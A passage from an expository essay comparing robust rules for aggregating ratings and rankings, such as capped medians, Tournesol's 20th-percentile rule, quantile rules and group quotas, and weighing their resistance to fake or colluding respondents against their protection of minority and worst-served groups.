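The largest gap in the example is four times the smallest, so with L = 0.1 the guarantee requires more than 1,280 ratings per item, and a tighter cap requires even more. The guarantee covers only unanimous preferences. The researchers conjecture that no capped rule could always recover a majority's preferences from such incomplete ratings.

The tests of Mehestan used simulated data with 150 voters and 300 items, and measured how closely the results matched the true preferences. The plain median did badly because it ignored differences in scale. Setting L to 0.1 reduced Mehestan's accuracy little when everyone was honest, and made it much more resistant to malicious voters than the uncapped version. When ratings were very scarce, simple rescaling followed by a median worked better. All the honest voters shared one set of preferences, so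 the tests couldn't measure harm to a minority.

A cap can also apply to each answer instead of each person. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) proves that each answer has limited influence in a method that combines ratings with comparisons. Under such a cap, somebody who submits 1,000 answers could have up to 1,000 times the influence of somebody who submits one, unless the developer also limits how many answers each person can submit.

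### A capped rule that favours the dissatisfied

Tournesol, a platform where volunteers score YouTube videos, uses a version that gives objections more weight. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2022), in *Solidago*, describe the system, which has aggregated over 190,000 comparisons from more than 10,000 users. It replaces the median with the 20th percentile, a score that about four fifths of users meet or exceed. Each person below the result pulls it down with a strength of 1, and each person above pulls it up with a strength of only 1/4. (The printed formula has these strengths the other way round, which would favour divisive videos and contradict the stated aim.)

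With L = 0.1 and 100 equally trusted users who all give a video 3, its score is 2.5. If 10 of them give it −3 instead, the score falls to 1.25, and if 25 do, it falls to −0.63. A small group can therefore affect the score, but no individual has a veto. Small groups lose this influence in larger surveys. Among 1,000 users, as many as 176 can give the video −3 without lowering its score.

### When the tail is the group to protect

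A theorem from June 2026 appears to favour the plain median. Nakada and Yoshimura (2026), in *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, consider options on a line, where each person has a favourite and likes options less as they move away from it in either direction. They require a rule to satisfy three conditions:

- *Efficiency*: it never chooses an option if everyone prefers some other option.
- *Peak-robustness*: it never chooses an option while leaving out another that a majority might prefer, given only what people's favourites are.
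- *Tail invariance*: changing only the lowest and highest favourites doesn't affect the result.

With an odd number of people, only the median satisfies all three. Any option above the median loses to it in a majority vote, because the median person and everyone below her prefer the median. By the same reasoning, any option below the median also loses to it. A rule that picks a single option must therefore pick the median to be peak-robust. Tail invariance is needed only to exclude rules that sometimes return every option.

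The argument thus depends mostly on the majority principle, not on the concern about outliers. Someone who wants to protect minorities can reject peak-robustness and keep tail invariance, which the trimmed mean also satisfies.

Nakada and Yoshimura also weaken peak-robustness, so that it excludes an option only if a majority would certainly prefer another. With some further conditions, this leaves only the *quantile rules*, which return a range of options. With 101 people, the range might run from the sixth-lowest favourite to the sixth-highest. It always includes the median, and the developer still has to choose an option within it. The cut-offs can differ between the two ends. They suggest that a planner setting a tax rate might reasonably give more weight to one end, but they consider it unacceptable to favour left or right in this way in ordinary politics.

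Ignoring how extreme responses are is easier to defend when people report opinions than when they report harms. If people report how readily an assistant should volunteer moral opinions, the median still counts an extreme respondent as one person on her side of it. But if they report how well the system serves them, the lowest ratings come from the people it serves worst. Trimming both ends would then discard the ratings of the people harmed most along with those of the people most satisfied.

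A one-sided cut-off is a better fit. If a developer expects at most ten fabricated respondents among 1,000, she could rank options by their eleventh-lowest rating. Ten fake respondents alone couldn't veto an option, but eleven sincere people could. The protection is limited, because the ten could still veto one if a single sincere objector joined them.

### A colluding bloc and a shared ranking

The rule by Liu and Moitra, which limits the effect of colluders who make up at most a tenth of voters, has to estimate a whole ranking. It assumes that honest rankings follow the *Mallows model*, in which a ranking's probability is proportional to:

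φ^(number of pairs in the opposite order to the central ranking)

φ is between 0 and 1, and a lower value means closer agreement. With three options and φ = 0.5, 38% of honest voters give the central ranking and 4.8% give its exact reverse. The colluders may read every honest ranking before choosing their own. The algorithm alternates between estimating the central ranking and estimating how the options' positions vary together, using each estimate to improve the other.

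The guarantee requires a very large electorate. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of voters must grow with (n/ε)², where n is the number of options and ε is the share of colluders. For ten options and 1% colluders, (n/ε)² is one million. A simple majority vote on each pair of options would also work if honest voters agree closely enough.

In this model, a sincere 8% of respondents with a different ranking are indistinguishable from colluders, so the guarantee ensures that they too have little effect. The method in *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* (2024) avoids this by returning a short list of estimates instead of one. The list has more entries than there are real groups, so it can include a close estimate for each group even when outliers outnumber the smallest one. Some entries may not match any real group, and a developer who needs one target still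 has to combine the entries or choose between them, as with separate agreements.

### How the rules compare

The next table applies the rules to options A, B and C. It shows how many of the 100 people must be outliers before C wins, and how many before A's score falls at all. The capped rules use L = 0.1 and a default of 0.

| Rule | Outliers needed for C to win | Outliers needed to lower A's score | What the developer must set |
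|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 1 | 1 | nothing |
| Average of the worst-off tenth | 8 | 1 | the share to protect |
| Capped 20th percentile | 19 | 14 | cap, default and percentile |
| 20th percentile | 20 | 20 | the percentile |
| Mean | 38 | 1 | nothing |
| Trimmed mean, 5% from each end | 39 | 6 | the share to trim |
| Median | 50 | 50 | nothing |
| Capped median | 50 | 47 | cap and default |

A rule that withstands seven fake respondents also overrules seven sincere ones, as the identification argument implies. Every rule that protects the worst off better than the mean does is also easier to attack, and the developer has to decide how large a group should be able to change the result. The average of the worst-off tenth is a reasonable compromise here, because it counts even one person's view but takes eight people to change the result.

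Trimming isn't worth using on a bounded scale. It raises the number of fakes needed only from 38 to 39, and it leaves groups of five or fewer with no influence over A's score. It is much more useful when there is no limit on the numbers people can report.

Most of these rules also require ratings that are comparable between people, but medians of preferred positions and the pessimistic median described earlier do not require them.

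### Verified identity

A developer can do better than the table suggests by using information beyond the reports. Tournesol fully trusts users whose email domain makes it hard to open many accounts. Hoang and colleagues say, for example, that the World Health Organization's domain qualifies and Proton Mail's doesn't. Trusted users can vouch for others, who then receive part of a vote. Removing any one person's vouches changes the total trust by at most four times that person's trust score, so nobody can create unlimited votes by vouching for fake accounts.

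Untrusted users still count a little, but for each video, the extra voting power they receive can't exceed two votes plus a tenth of the trusted total. If 50 fully trusted users have publicly rated a video, accounts with no trust share at most seven votes. With L = 0.1, those seven votes can move the score by at most 0.7, however many fake accounts share them.

The same limit applies to 10,000 sincere people who have no suitable email address and know nobody who can vouch for them. Isolated people are the most likely to be in this position, and they may also be among those the system serves worst. Tournesol also halves the weight of private ratings, because outsiders can't audit them. That penalises anyone who fears retaliation for an honest answer.

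### Fixed group quotas

A developer can also reserve a fixed share of the total weight for each group. In the earlier example, groups of 900, 90 and 10 rated option A at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and everyone rated B at 0.5. If each group has a third of the weight, A averages 0.7. If all ten members of the smallest group changed their ratings of A to 0, that average would fall to 0.5, level with B. Under group maximin, B would win if only two of them made that change.

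A quota limits a captured group's influence but doesn't prevent capture. If 90 fabricated respondents join the group of ten, they control 90% of its weight, or 30% of the total. Each genuine member of that group also has 90 times the weight of someone in the largest group, which people in other groups may not accept.

Large weights are particularly dangerous with a median. In Malkani's skin-lesion data, one centre held 53.4% of the training images. When the server weighted centres by size, that centre alone determined the weighted median, so the rule failed if the centre was malicious. Attackers need half of the weight, which far fewer than half of the participants may hold.

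Reserving places in the survey is safer than reserving weight. If the developer recruits 200 genuine members of the smallest group instead of ten, an attacker needs 41 fabricated members rather than three to make B win under group maximin. But 200 people with a rare need may be hard to find, and confirming that they have it can mean asking for medical records or other private evidence. If the developer accepts their word instead, anyone willing to lie can take a reserved place.
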